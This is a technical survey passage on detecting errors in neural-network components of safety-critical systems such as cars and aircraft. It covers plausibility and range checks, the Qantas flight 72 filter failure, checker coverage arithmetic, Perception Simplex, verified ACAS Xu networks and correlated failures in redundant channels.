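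Doran and Veljanovska (2024), in *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee*, describe a plausibility check for stop signs, which are octagonal. The system accepts the label "Stop" only if a separate program confirms the shape. The program measures the distance from the centre of the shape to each point on its edge. For an octagon, this distance has eight peaks, one at each corner. The program turns the curve of distances into a short string of characters, which it can compare with other strings using little computation. Engineers can explain every step to a safety assessor, which they cannot do for the neural network. Labels that do not affect safety, such as a parking ban, need no confirmation.

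The shape program uses the same camera image as the classifier, so snow on the sign can cause both to fail. A branch that covers two corners might cause only the shape program to fail, and the system would then reject a correctly recognised stop sign. Ignoring the sign after such a disagreement would be dangerous, but the car could slow down until it has a better view.

Salay and Czarnecki use their height rule more cautiously. If the detector has low confidence that an object is a pedestrian, the car treats it as one anyway, unless the object is more than 8 feet tall. The rule therefore only exempts tall objects, such as lamp posts and lorries, from this caution. A mistake in the rule can still be dangerous, but only for tall objects the detector was already unsure about.

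### Whether a classifier's output can have a range

Serban thinks that the probabilities a deep network returns cannot be range-checked. He reports that Salay and Czarnecki consider it possible to check the output and detect errors in the data, but he cites research showing that small manipulations of an input are very hard to detect.

Salay and Czarnecki write that machine learning does not affect range checks, but that plausibility checks, detection of data errors and external monitors work only within the scope of a partial specification. They give no reason to expect such a specification to cover every error.

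Serban is right about the probabilities themselves. Softmax always keeps them between 0 and 1, so a range check on them passes whether the label is right or wrong. The check can only catch a calculation that fails to return valid numbers. Labels such as "bird" have no order, so a range check cannot be applied to them either.

A label can still be wrong for a given situation, and the drone example relies on this. The rule "if the label is *bird*, the altitude must be below 30,000 feet" is a range check on altitude that applies only when the label is *bird*. Doran and Veljanovska mention a related technique, caging, which compares a classifier's output with a set of permissible outputs. Ordinary range checks still work on numerical outputs, such as the position and size of a box around each object.

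Serban's point about manipulated inputs counts against input checks more than output checks. If an attacker changes every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, each pixel stays within its normal range and the image passes the input check. The same attack could make the model label a cloud as a "bird", but it would not change the altimeter reading that an output check could use.

The disagreement also arises partly because they discuss different systems. Salay and Czarnecki assume that a learned component does one defined job within a conventional design, and they exclude networks that learn the whole path from sensor to actuator. Serban's doubts about fault detection concern those networks, which don't label objects as pedestrians, so software can't check whether a labelled pedestrian has a plausible height. Software can check that a steering command is within known limits, but a command to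 drive straight on can pass that check and still make the car hit someone.

In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg and colleagues (2018) also favoured checks from outside the network. After a literature review and workshops with Swedish automotive experts, they recommended "safety cage" architectures, which place safeguards around a network.

### Why software architects warned against too many limits

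Myllyaho and colleagues asked their five architects, who worked for Finnish companies, which checks they had used. The answers show how such checks behave in practice, but provide little evidence about safety-critical systems because the architects had experience mainly in media, banking, telecommunications and consulting.

The architects rarely used input checkers. Fixed limits on inputs helped to keep out broken or incomplete data, and some systems replaced extreme values instead of rejecting them. For example, a bank might not know how its model handles an exceptionally high income, so it can substitute a lower figure that is still "high enough" and known to work. Only one architect had checked whether inputs were unlike the training data, and found it extremely useful, mainly because the unusual inputs showed which training data was missing.

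The architects considered fixed limits on outputs more useful. A person's age cannot be negative, two passengers should not get the same seat, and executives might refuse to approve an automatic pricing model without a minimum and maximum price. In each case, someone can recognise an unacceptable output with certainty.

Beyond such cases, they advised against fixed limits. The assumption behind a limit may be wrong from the start or become wrong when the data or the model changes, and the system then blocks valid values. Too many output limits can also restrict a model to the answers its designers expected, which defeats the purpose of learning from data. In addition, Python, which many machine-learning projects use, determines a value's type only while the program runs, so a developer who tries to limit an input may corrupt it instead.

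False rejections also add up across checks. If a system applies 20 independent checks and each rejects one correct output in 1,000, together they reject 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, of correct outputs. For a car that reads 300 signs correctly on a drive, that is about six readings. Designers can estimate this loss before deployment by having a new check record the outputs it would reject without rejecting them.

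All five architects brought up monitoring the statistics of the inputs over time, a different kind of check that the researchers had not suggested. Several also recommended this for outputs. If a program that used to approve half of all loan applications suddenly approves all of them, something has probably gone wrong, even if each approval looks reasonable. Salay and Czarnecki similarly suggest checking whether the heights of detected pedestrians follow a known distribution. Such monitoring can reveal a gradual change that no fixed limit would catch, but it cannot stop a single wrong output.

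### The angle-of-attack filter on Qantas flight 72

A check can work for years and still fail in a situation that nobody considered. On 7 October 2008, the flight-control computers of Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 cruising from Singapore to Perth, suddenly pushed the nose down. The computers used no machine learning, but they relied on a consistency check, and *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), explains how that check failed.

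The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the computers lower the nose when the angle gets too high. The A330 had one sensor for this angle on the left side and two close together on the right. For most measurements, the computers used the median of three values, which a single wrong value can hardly affect. But when the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both sensors on the right could be wrong in the same way and outvote the left one. For the angle of attack, the computers therefore averaged the left sensor and one of the right sensors, and used the median only as a check:

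1. Compare each sensor's value with the median of all three.
2. If one of the two averaged values is too far from the median, ignore both and use the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a sensor's value stays too far from the median for more than 1 second, reject that source for the rest of the flight and use the third sensor in its place.
4. After the 1.2 seconds, accept the current average once, without comparing it with the median or limiting how fast it can change.
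5. Return to normal operation.

A single short spike had no effect, because it was over before step 4. A lasting error had no effect either, because step 3 removed its source. But two short spikes could have an effect if the second was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the start of the first.

On flight 72, one of the three units that supplied the sensor data began sending spikes. Airbus later reproduced the dive in a simulation with a spike of 50.6° from one sensor and a correct value of 2.3° from the other. The two values averaged about 26°, and the computers reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the pitch. The dive threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The ATSB counted injuries to nine of the 12 crew members and at least 110 of the 303 passengers. A second, weaker dive followed less than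 three minutes after the first.

The other two units were working normally throughout, so a comparison with the median at step 4 would have exposed the spike. The software skipped that comparison as a result of a test flight in December 1991, in which an earlier version rejected the correct left sensor because both right sensors were temporarily wrong. Airbus redesigned the check and added the 1.2-second wait, which was the longest time the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring. After that, the computers had to take a current value, which made it possible for a wrong one to get through.

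The safety assessment had identified that the aircraft could enter a dive that the crew could not counteract. The only cause it found was two units giving wrong values at the same time, with a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The engineers had also considered spikes from a single unit, but concluded that the software could handle them. The check relied on the assumption that spikes were rare. In the engineers' experience, a flight had very few, if any, and the unit's manufacturer had not identified repeated spikes as a possible failure.

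This assumption was very nearly right. The ATSB knew of no other such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, a rate within the certification limit for an event of this severity. Airbus has since changed the software.

The same check would do much worse with a classifier, because classifiers make errors far more often. Suppose a detector processes 25 images a second, 1% of its outputs are wrong, and the errors are independent. An error then starts a wait about every 5.2 seconds, or roughly 690 times an hour. The system accepts one output unchecked at the end of each wait, and that output has a 1% chance of being wrong, so about seven wrong outputs an hour would get through. The number would be higher if errors tended to cluster.

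## Partial fault detection by a simpler checker

A sanity check needs a fact that engineers know in advance, such as how tall a pedestrian can be. Without one, a second, simpler algorithm can examine the same situation and look for one kind of error in the model's output. For example, a program that measures distances with a laser can find something solid in the road where the neural network reported nothing, even though it cannot tell a person from a dustbin. Serban does not define partial fault detection, but the most useful definition is the detection of some named classes of error, with no claim about the others.

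### Detection coverage and false alarms

Two probabilities describe such a checker. The *detection coverage* c is the probability that it flags an output, given that the output is wrong. The *false-alarm rate* f is the probability that it flags an output, given that the output is correct. If a share ε of the model's outputs is wrong and the system rejects every flagged output, then

residual error = ε · (1 − c)

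false rejections = (1 − ε) · f

The first line follows from the definition. The system accepts a wrong output only when the model is wrong, which has probability ε, and the checker then misses the error, which has probability 1 − c. The drop in errors that Khokhar and colleagues calculate for a confidence threshold is the same quantity as c.

Take 10,000 outputs from a model that is wrong 1% of the time, and a checker with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 99 correct outputs, whatever its coverage:

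| Detection coverage | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Residual error | Share of rejections that are deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 0.4% | 38% |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 0.1% | 48% |
| 99% | 99 | 1 | 0.01% | 50% |

Going from 90% to 99% removes nine of every ten remaining errors. Even at 99%, half of the rejections are false because correct outputs are much more common than wrong ones.

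A partial checker usually catches some classes of error and none of the others, so c depends on how common each class is:

c = w₁ · c₁ + w₂ · c₂ + …

where wᵢ is the share of all errors that belong to class i, and cᵢ is the coverage within that class. Suppose that 60% of a detector's errors are missed obstacles and 40% are wrong labels. A checker that catches every missed obstacle and no wrong label has a coverage of 60%. If a new version of the detector misses fewer obstacles, so that they make up only 20% of its errors, the coverage falls to 20% although nobody has changed the checker.

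### Why the hardware figures do not carry over

The figures 60%, 90% and 99% come from functional-safety standards, which use them to separate low, medium and high *diagnostic coverage* of hardware. IEC 61508, the general standard from which the car industry derived ISO 26262, defines diagnostic coverage as the share of dangerous hardware failures that automatic tests detect during operation.

A checker for a neural network is hard to rate in the same way, because the hardware figures rest on knowledge that engineers do not have about models. A memory cell or a sensor can fail in a limited number of known ways, such as getting stuck at one value. Engineers can estimate how often each failure occurs and work out which ones a given test detects. They have no such list for a road-sign classifier. Its errors depend on the images it receives, so the mix of errors and the checker's coverage can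 change when the car enters another country or the season changes.

A test that runs every few seconds will soon find a broken sensor, because the sensor stays broken. But a classifier may be wrong about one image and right about the next, so the checker has only one chance to catch each error.

The same coverage also leaves very different numbers of undetected failures, depending on the failure rate. If a hardware component fails dangerously once in 10 million hours, 99% coverage leaves one undetected failure in a billion hours. A classifier that processes ten images a second and is wrong on 1% of them makes 360 errors an hour, and 99% coverage leaves 3.6 of those undetected. Rating the classifier's coverage "high" would therefore be misleading unless the error rate were also reported.

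### Checking one property of an output

Verifying a result can be much easier than producing it. Finding a good route through traffic is difficult, but checking that a given route avoids a known obstacle requires only simple geometry. *Partial verification* uses this difference by having a simple algorithm that engineers can prove correct check one property of the complex model's output. The check gives no assurance about the output's other properties.

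A camera-based landing system allows this kind of check if a network finds the four corners of a runway in an image and the system knows the runway's dimensions. The corners give eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. The software can therefore calculate the position and orientation that best fit the corners, work out where the corners should appear from there, and compare the result with the network's output. Satellite-navigation receivers run a similar test when they receive more signals than they need.

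If the network misplaces one corner badly, the four corners will usually not fit any possible view of the runway, and the system can reject the output. But the check only tests whether the corners are consistent with one another, so it cannot detect when the network has found all four corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions.

### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies partial verification to self-driving cars. It starts from four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three of them, the driving system did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, the software changed its classification of a pedestrian and then ignored the person. The design therefore checks for one class of error, obstacles that the network has missed. Its name refers to Simplex, an older pattern in which a simple, reliable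 controller takes over from a complex one.

Bansal and colleagues show mathematically that a car can avoid collisions if it knows which parts of the road obstacles occupy, even if it doesn't know what the obstacles are. This avoids Salay and Czarnecki's grounding problem, the need to recognise a pedestrian before checking for one. The checker therefore reduces each obstacle to a line on the road that the car must not cross. Placing the line too close to the car only makes the car more cautious, but there must be a strict limit on how far beyond the obstacle the checker can place it.

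The checker uses a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams, and an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. The lidar has a vertical stack of beams that rotates. For each direction, the central part of the algorithm separates obstacles from the road as follows:

1. Start with the lowest beam, which must hit the road.
2. Calculate the slope of the line from each point that a beam hits to the next point up.
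3. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one step to the next, mark the point as part of an obstacle, along with all points above it.

The algorithm's advantage over a neural network is that engineers can calculate which obstacles it will find. The slope is 0° on a flat road and 90° on an upright surface. If two neighbouring beams hit the surface, the slope goes from 0° to 90° in two steps, so at least one step is 45° or more. That is far above the 10° threshold, so the algorithm cannot miss the obstacle as long as the lidar records both beams.

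Bansal and colleagues published an earlier form of this analysis in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), which also covers leaning surfaces, objects raised above the road, sloping ground and small measurement errors. For the lidar used in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving data, the smallest obstacle height the algorithm is certain to detect stayed below half a metre at all distances up to 75 metres.

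While the car is driving, the checker compares the obstacles it detects with those the network detects. If the network has detected something that covers the same part of the road as the checker's obstacle, the checker does nothing. Otherwise, it calculates whether the car and the obstacle could collide before the car can stop, and brakes hard if they could.

Braking helps only if the checker detects the obstacle early enough, so the design also limits the car's speed to

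v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the deceleration, L the computing delay and D the distance available for stopping. In the simulated car, a was 7.5 m/s² and L was 0.01 seconds. For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, about the height of the back of a saloon car, the limit came to 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. This implies a D of only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres. Low objects far away fall between its beams.

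The value for L was optimistic. In the timing measurements, the slowest obstacle detection and the slowest decision together took about 0.048 seconds, excluding time spent waiting for data. Using this figure lowers the limit to 17.4 m/s. A further wait of 0.1 seconds would lower it to 16.7 m/s, or 60 km/h. Such mistakes are easy to fix in this design because anyone can put a corrected value into the formula.

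#### What the experiments found

The first experiment tested the lidar algorithm on 16 scenes from the Waymo data, all in clear weather. The scenes contained 93,030 labelled obstacles beyond the lidar's nearest range, of which 7,565 were at risk of a collision with the car. An automatic comparison showed that the algorithm had detected 7,402 of these and possibly missed 163. Bansal and colleagues inspected the 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed none of them. In 153 cases, the label was larger than the object or in the wrong place, and in the other ten, the algorithm had split one vehicle into two.

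Finding no misses in 7,565 cases would put the true miss rate below 0.04% with 95% confidence if the cases were independent, but they are not. For instance, all ten split detections came from one vehicle in consecutive frames. The researchers also judged the doubtful cases themselves and did not report how often the algorithm found obstacles that were not there.

This experiment measures how often the algorithm detects an obstacle, not the detection coverage c, which is the probability that it detects an obstacle the network has missed. Coverage could be lower than the measured rate if both methods have trouble with the same obstacles, such as small distant ones. The proof is more useful here than the experiment because it holds for every obstacle that meets its conditions, including those the network misses.

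The second experiment tested the braking in a simulator. A car drove towards a stationary vehicle at one of eight speeds, from one of ten distances. Bansal and colleagues compared a car running the ordinary driving software, one that braked from the first moment, and one whose network detections they had deleted so that the checker had to step in. They ran each combination ten times, for 2,400 runs in total. Below the speed limit of 17.71 m/s, the car with the deleted detections did as well as the car that braked from the start, which is the best possible result. Above the limit, it collided more often. The speeds were 5 m/s apart, so the experiment showed that the design worked at 15 m/s but did not test the exact limit.

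#### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof applies only to obstacles that are stationary or moving away. If a child runs into the road, the checker may well detect the child and brake, but nobody has shown that the car will stop in time. The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. Depth Clustering then filters out noise and groups the remaining points into objects, and a mistake in these later steps could remove a real obstacle.

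Weather is another limit. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. In haze, the simulated lidar would reach 10 metres, and the formula would allow about 44 km/h. In dense fog, it would reach only 1 metre, but its lowest beam hits the road 3.9 metres ahead, so the conditions of the proof would not hold at any speed.

The checker also leaves every other class of error to the network. If the network labels a cyclist as a parked car and so predicts that the cyclist will not move, the checker does nothing, because the network has detected the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues accept this limitation deliberately. In their example, a deer jumps in front of the car. The checker brakes while the network misses the deer, but stops intervening once the network detects it, even if the car then hits the deer. Swerving might cause a worse crash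 with another vehicle, and the checker cannot compare the two outcomes.

### A verified network with the original tables as backup

For some tasks, engineers can find a network's errors before it goes into service. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Every second, it takes the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft and looks up one of five instructions in a set of tables. The instructions are to continue as before, or to turn left or right, weakly or strongly. The tables take up about 4 GB, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives the memory of a recent flight-management computer as 512 MB.

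Neural networks can approximate the tables in about 150 MB, but they sometimes give a different instruction. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), which analysed how such networks and the aircraft behave together, reached the conclusion in its title. Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, therefore keep part of the tables as a backup:

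1. Train the networks on the complete tables. Overfitting, which engineers normally try to avoid, is welcome here, because the tables already contain all the cases.
2. Divide the space of possible inputs into boxes whose corners are neighbouring table entries.
3. For each box, use formal verification to find out which instructions the network can give anywhere inside it.
4. If the network might give an instruction that the tables do not contain for that box, store the box and its table entries.
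5. In flight, check whether the current input lies in a stored box. If it does, use the table, and otherwise use the network.

The fallback in step 5 is nearly as fast as the network and gives the reference answer, so rejecting the network costs almost nothing.

Damour and colleagues ran the verification for one pair of aircraft speeds, which gave 304,000 boxes. Published figures for the backup's size differ. Damour and colleagues give about 4 kB for each of their two best network designs, while Christensen and colleagues attribute backups of 162 kB and 39 kB to the same study. Each box takes 24 bytes, so the backup holds between about 170 and 6,750 boxes. The network was therefore used for between 97.8% and 99.9% of the boxes tested.

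With all the speeds in the tables, there would be about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many as these. Damour and colleagues argue that the chosen speeds are the worst case most of the time, which leaves open that other speeds are sometimes worse. Verifying the one pair of speeds took between 48 and 63 hours, so verifying all 121 pairs at the same rate would take at least 240 days, unless several computers shared the work.

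The verified property is also weaker than exact agreement with the tables. In 13% of the boxes, the tables give different instructions at different corners, and the network may give any of those instructions anywhere in the box. If the instruction is "strong left" at one corner and "strong right" at another, the network passes with either. This may be reasonable where both turns are equally safe, but the check does not establish that they are.

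Christensen and colleagues use a simpler method on open-source approximations of the horizontal and vertical versions of the system. They run each network on every entry of its table and store corrections for the entries it gets wrong. A horizontal network has 53,792 entries to reproduce, and a vertical one has about 4.1 million. Good designs were right on at least 97% of the data. With the corrections included, the horizontal system was almost a thousand times smaller than its tables, and the vertical one was more than ten times smaller.

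This method guarantees the right instruction at every table entry, but a real aircraft's state nearly always falls between entries. Damour and colleagues' boxes cover the space between entries but require much longer calculations.

Both designs catch every disagreement with the tables, because the tables hold the correct answer for every listed case. The method suits networks that compress a known function, but no such table exists for photographs of road signs. Neither design would detect a mistake in the tables themselves.

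### Range limits against flipped bits

Radiation or electrical interference can flip a single bit in a computer's memory, for example from 0 to 1. Such a flip can make one of a network's weights enormous. A 32-bit floating-point number stores its size in eight exponent bits, and in a typical weight the highest of these is 0. Flipping it multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, so 0.01 becomes about 3.4 · 10³⁶. The huge value then spreads through the later layers and can change the label.

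In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) recorded the smallest and largest values in each part of a network on ordinary training images, and used them as limits. For ResNet-50, the upper limits lay between 1 and 45. While the network is in use, extra layers compare every value with these limits and treat any value outside them as a sign of a fault.

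Geissler and colleagues then flipped random bits in three image classifiers. The limits detected at least 98.9% of the cases in which a flip turned a correct label into a wrong one. Without flipped bits, they raised no alarms on the test images. The layers can also repair the damage by setting the excessive values to zero. With ten flips per image, all in the sign and exponent bits of the weights, ResNet-50 misclassified 49.9% of the images it had previously classified correctly. The repair reduced this to 0.0%.

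A coverage of 99% is meaningful here, as in other hardware, because engineers can list every bit that might flip, and flips occur regardless of what the camera sees. However, the coverage applies only to flipped bits. When a classifier misclassifies a snow-covered sign, its internal values usually lie within their normal ranges, so range limits do not detect the error. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of images because of its training and on one in a million because of flipped bits, range limits remove only about 0.01% of its errors.

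### Small networks that decide most cases

Designers can train a large network together with smaller ones that are simple enough to analyse, instead of checking the large network afterwards. *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks* (Brassart and Simon, 2025) does this for yes-or-no decisions. The combined model outputs "yes" if the large network or any of the small ones does. Software can convert a small network into a diagram of yes-or-no tests, on which engineers can prove properties such as "the output does not depend on the person's sex". The proof holds for every "yes" that comes from that small network.

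The networks have to be very small. Converting one with ten internal units took 0.018 seconds when it had five inputs and about 45 minutes when it had 25. On four tabular datasets, none of them safety-critical, a single small network still accounted for 75% to 94% of the combined model's "yes" answers.

These percentages measure how many decisions engineers can analyse, not how many are right. In the runs with three small networks, between 23% and 34% of all "yes" answers were wrong. The large network cannot overrule a small one that wrongly answers "yes", so training penalises such mistakes more heavily. "No" answers have no guarantee. If "yes" meant "the road is clear", the small networks, which are the least reliable components, could override a cautious answer from the large one, so the designer would have to define "yes" as the cautious answer.

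### Whether the missed errors are the dangerous ones

A checker with high coverage can still miss the most dangerous errors. Suppose a sign classifier makes 100 errors, of which 90 confuse two kinds of parking sign and 10 mistake a speed limit of 30 for 80. A checker that catches all the parking errors and none of the others has a coverage of 90%, but the car is as likely to speed as before.

Easy cases tend to dominate an average. In the ACAS Xu tables, 95% of the instructions for aircraft more than 10,000 feet apart are "clear of conflict", compared with only 15% for aircraft less than 5,000 feet apart. A network can get most of the long-distance instructions right without learning much. Damour and colleagues found that their networks agreed with the tables less often at shorter distances, where a wrong turn matters most.

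The remedy is to measure coverage on hazardous errors alone:

residual hazardous error = ε_h · (1 − c_h)

where ε_h is the share of outputs that are wrong in a dangerous way, and c_h is the probability that the checker flags such an output. IEC 61508 already does this for hardware, since its definition counts only dangerous failures. Perception Simplex builds the distinction into the checker, which reacts only to missed obstacles that the car could hit. In the Waymo scenes, those were 8% of the obstacles.

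Geissler and colleagues separated critical errors from others in a classifier that labels traffic-camera images. They sorted the labels into three groups, from most to least vulnerable: pedestrians and cyclists, vehicles, and background. They counted an error as critical if it moved an object to a less vulnerable group, for example from "pedestrian" to "car". With ten flipped bits in the weights, 33.1% of labels became wrong and 12.0% were critical errors. Cutting excessive values back to the limit reduced these figures to 4.1% and 1.5%. Both error rates fell by about 88%, so the overall figure was not misleading in this case.

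Which errors are hazardous depends on the whole system. They count a false "pedestrian" as harmless because it makes a car more cautious, but it is not harmless if the car brakes hard in front of other traffic. A coverage measured for one vehicle may therefore not apply to another with the same classifier and checker.

Measuring c_h also takes far more data. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%, a designer needs 29 hazardous errors, and the checker must catch all of them. Showing 99% coverage takes 299. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of images and a tenth of those errors are hazardous, collecting 299 hazardous errors requires about 300,000 labelled images. A classifier that makes fewer errors needs even more images. Designers can create errors artificially, as Bansal and colleagues did by deleting detections, but this tests the checker only on errors that somebody thought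 of.

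## Partial N-self-checking and small-scale heterogeneous redundancy

When a checker rejects an output, the system needs something to replace it. Perception Simplex brakes, and the ACAS Xu backup uses a stored table. N-self-checking programming is a classical method for designing the check and the replacement together. Serban suggested its "partial" form as a model.

### How the classical design works

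*Definition and Analysis of Hardware- and Software-Fault-Tolerant Architectures* (Laprie, Arlat and colleagues, 1990) defines a self-checking component as either one program with an acceptance test or two programs, written separately for the same job, with a comparison of their results. N-self-checking programming runs at least two such components in parallel. One is active and delivers its results, while the others are "hot" spares that do the same calculations without delivering the results. *Fault Tolerant Computing*, an overview of software fault tolerance, derives the design from a close examination of systems already in use and presents it alongside two other approaches, recovery blocks and N-version programming.

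Suppose that programs A1 and A2 form the active component and B1 and B2 form the spare. All four calculate the angle of an aircraft's elevator, the surface that raises or lowers the nose. One cycle works as follows:

1. All four programs read the sensors and calculate an angle.
2. Each component compares its two results. A1 and A2 return 4.2° and 9.0°, and B1 and B2 return 4.1° and 4.3°.
3. A component fails its check if its results differ by more than a fixed limit, say 0.5°. Here the active component fails.
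4. The system disconnects the active component and delivers the spare's result of 4.1°.
5. From the next cycle on, the former spare is the active component.

The comparison does not show whether A1 or A2 was wrong, so the system drops both. Switching to the spare takes almost no time because the spare has already calculated its result. The system also drops any spare that fails its own check, so it does not switch to a component already known to be faulty.

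The flight-control computers of the Airbus A320 work this way. Each computer has a control channel and a monitoring channel with different software. If their commands differ by too much for too long, the computer stops controlling the affected surface and another computer takes over. Two types of computer, with different processors, can move the elevators.

The comparison cannot detect an error that both programs make. On Qantas flight 72, for example, the mistake was in the design of the angle-of-attack filter, so separately written programs that followed the design would have shared it.

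The mechanism that chooses the active component can also fail. In a lecture, Rushby (2009) describes an airliner that lost power in two engines near the end of a flight in February 2005 because some of its tanks were almost empty. The aircraft had two fuel-control computers, and the one rated "healthiest" was supposed to control the data bus. Both had faults, and the system chose the one that could not send anything over the bus. Further backups did not start because the computers had not reported that both had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

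### What a partial version could leave out

The classical N-self-checking design, when it checks by comparison, needs four programs that can each do the whole job. Serban considers this impossible for tasks that only neural networks do well. A partial check avoids the problem because the second channel only does a small part of the job. Serban expects such checks to lead to "ensemble or cascading redundancy".

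With no settled definition to follow, any concrete design is a construction. A reasonable one keeps the spare running at all times and makes one or more of these elements partial:

| Element | Classical form | Partial form | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property compared | The whole result | One property, such as whether the path is clear | All other properties, such as what an object is |
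| Inputs covered | All inputs | Inputs for which the check works, such as distances under 40 metres | Outputs for all other inputs |
| Channels with their own check | All channels | Only some, such as the active one | Failures of the other channels |

A spare is worth checking even though it does nothing most of the time, because it may already be broken when it is needed. If a spare breaks on average once in 10,000 hours of driving and a garage tests it every 2,000 hours, there is about a 9% chance that it is already broken at a random moment. If it tests itself every second, that chance is close to zero, at least for the faults that the test can detect.

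### A camera network and a radar

Consider a car with two channels. The active channel is a neural network that detects and labels objects in camera images. The spare is a radar with a simple program that can keep the car at a safe distance from anything ahead, but cannot read signs or choose a route. The two channels share only one question, which is whether there is an obstacle in the car's path within 40 metres:

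1. The network lists the objects it has detected, and software reduces the list to "obstacle" or "clear".
2. The radar channel tests itself. Signposts and other stationary objects should approach at the speed the wheels measure. If they do not, the radar channel drops out and the car slows down, because it has lost its check.
3. The radar channel also reports "obstacle" or "clear".
4. If the network reports "clear" and the radar reports "obstacle", the system rejects the network's output.
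5. The radar channel then controls the speed until the two agree again.

When only the network reports an obstacle, the system keeps the network's answer. A pedestrian reflects radar much more weakly than a car does, so a clear radar reading is poor evidence that nobody is there.

Suppose an obstacle is present in 1,000 of 100,000 cases. The network misses 20 obstacles, and the radar misses 10% of all obstacles. The radar also reports an obstacle in 0.5% of the 99,000 clear cases, for example because of a metal cover in the road. If the two channels miss obstacles independently, the radar catches 18 of the network's 20 misses. It also causes 495 false rejections, so only 3.5% of the rejections are correct. By the cost rule for thresholds, the check is worth having only if a rejection does less than 3.5% of the harm of a missed obstacle. Easing off the accelerator probably meets this condition,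 but hard braking may not.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the channels fail independently. Both may have trouble detecting a child half hidden behind a parked car. If the radar misses half of the obstacles that the network misses, ten go undetected instead of two, even though the radar still misses only 10% of obstacles overall. The channels can also fail together because of something they share. If both use the same steering sensor to predict the car's path, a wrong reading makes both check the wrong lane.

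### Why separately written programs fail together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification, without working together. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed on only about 0.07% of inputs on average, but two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times. Given the individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases.

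Programs can fail together without any contact between their authors, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee had put this into a formula in 1985. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. The probability that two independently chosen programs both fail, averaged over all inputs, is

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The second term is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose a sign classifier is wrong on 0.1% of clean signs and 9.1% of snowy ones, and a tenth of all signs are snowy. Its overall error rate is 1%. If two such classifiers had independent errors, both would be wrong on one sign in 10,000. But snowy signs are hard for both, so both classifiers are wrong on about eight in 10,000, even if their errors are independent within each group.

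Suppose instead that the second channel handles snow well but has trouble with a different tenth of the signs, such as those next to large metal structures. With the same error rates as before, both channels are wrong on only about 0.2 signs in 10,000, fewer than if their errors were independent. Diversity therefore helps when the second channel tends to err on different inputs, even if it is no more accurate than the first.

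### How often neural networks make the same mistake

Neural networks share errors to a similar extent. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) compared pairs of small networks on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. A fully connected network, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, got 160 digits wrong. A convolutional network, which looks for small local patterns anywhere in the image, got 42 wrong. If their errors were independent, the expected number of digits that both got wrong would be less than one. The published percentages imply that both were wrong on 25 digits and gave the same wrong answer on 19 of them.

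A comparison cannot detect those 19 errors. If the convolutional network is the active channel, the results for three possible partners are:

| Partner of the convolutional network | Errors caught (of 42) | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type, two-bit weights and activations | 18 | 24 | 12 |
| Same type, two-bit activations | 21 | 21 | 25 |
| Fully connected network | 23 | 19 | 135 |

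All three partners catch about half of the errors. The fully connected network catches slightly more, but a difference of two to five errors could be due to chance. It also rejects far more correct outputs because it is less accurate. Only 15% of the outputs it rejects are wrong, compared with 60% for the partner in the first row.

Doran and Reif also gave one trained network the same image 10,000 times, and the result never changed, so comparing identical copies of the network can reveal only hardware faults.

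Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured the overlap as a correlation ρ. It is 0 if the errors of two networks are independent and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same inputs. If each network has error rate p, then

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

If two sign classifiers each misclassify 100 of 10,000 signs and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one sign. With an error correlation of ρ = 0.01, both will be wrong on about two signs, and with ρ = 0.6, on about 60. Even a small correlation can therefore contribute more to the joint error rate than the product of the two individual rates. Comparing the outputs would catch some of these 60 errors, because the classifiers may choose different wrong labels.

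In experiments with small convolutional networks, even the most diverse pairs had correlations of 0.58 on handwritten letters and 0.65 on the CIFAR-10 photographs. These networks differed in training images, number of layers and method of setting initial weights.

Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. For the most diverse pair on letters, the correlation was about 1 in the least uncertain group and 0.27 in the most uncertain. A second network therefore helps least with confident errors, which a confidence threshold also fails to remove. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the labels, in which case both networks could be right.

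### Voting, abstaining and reloading

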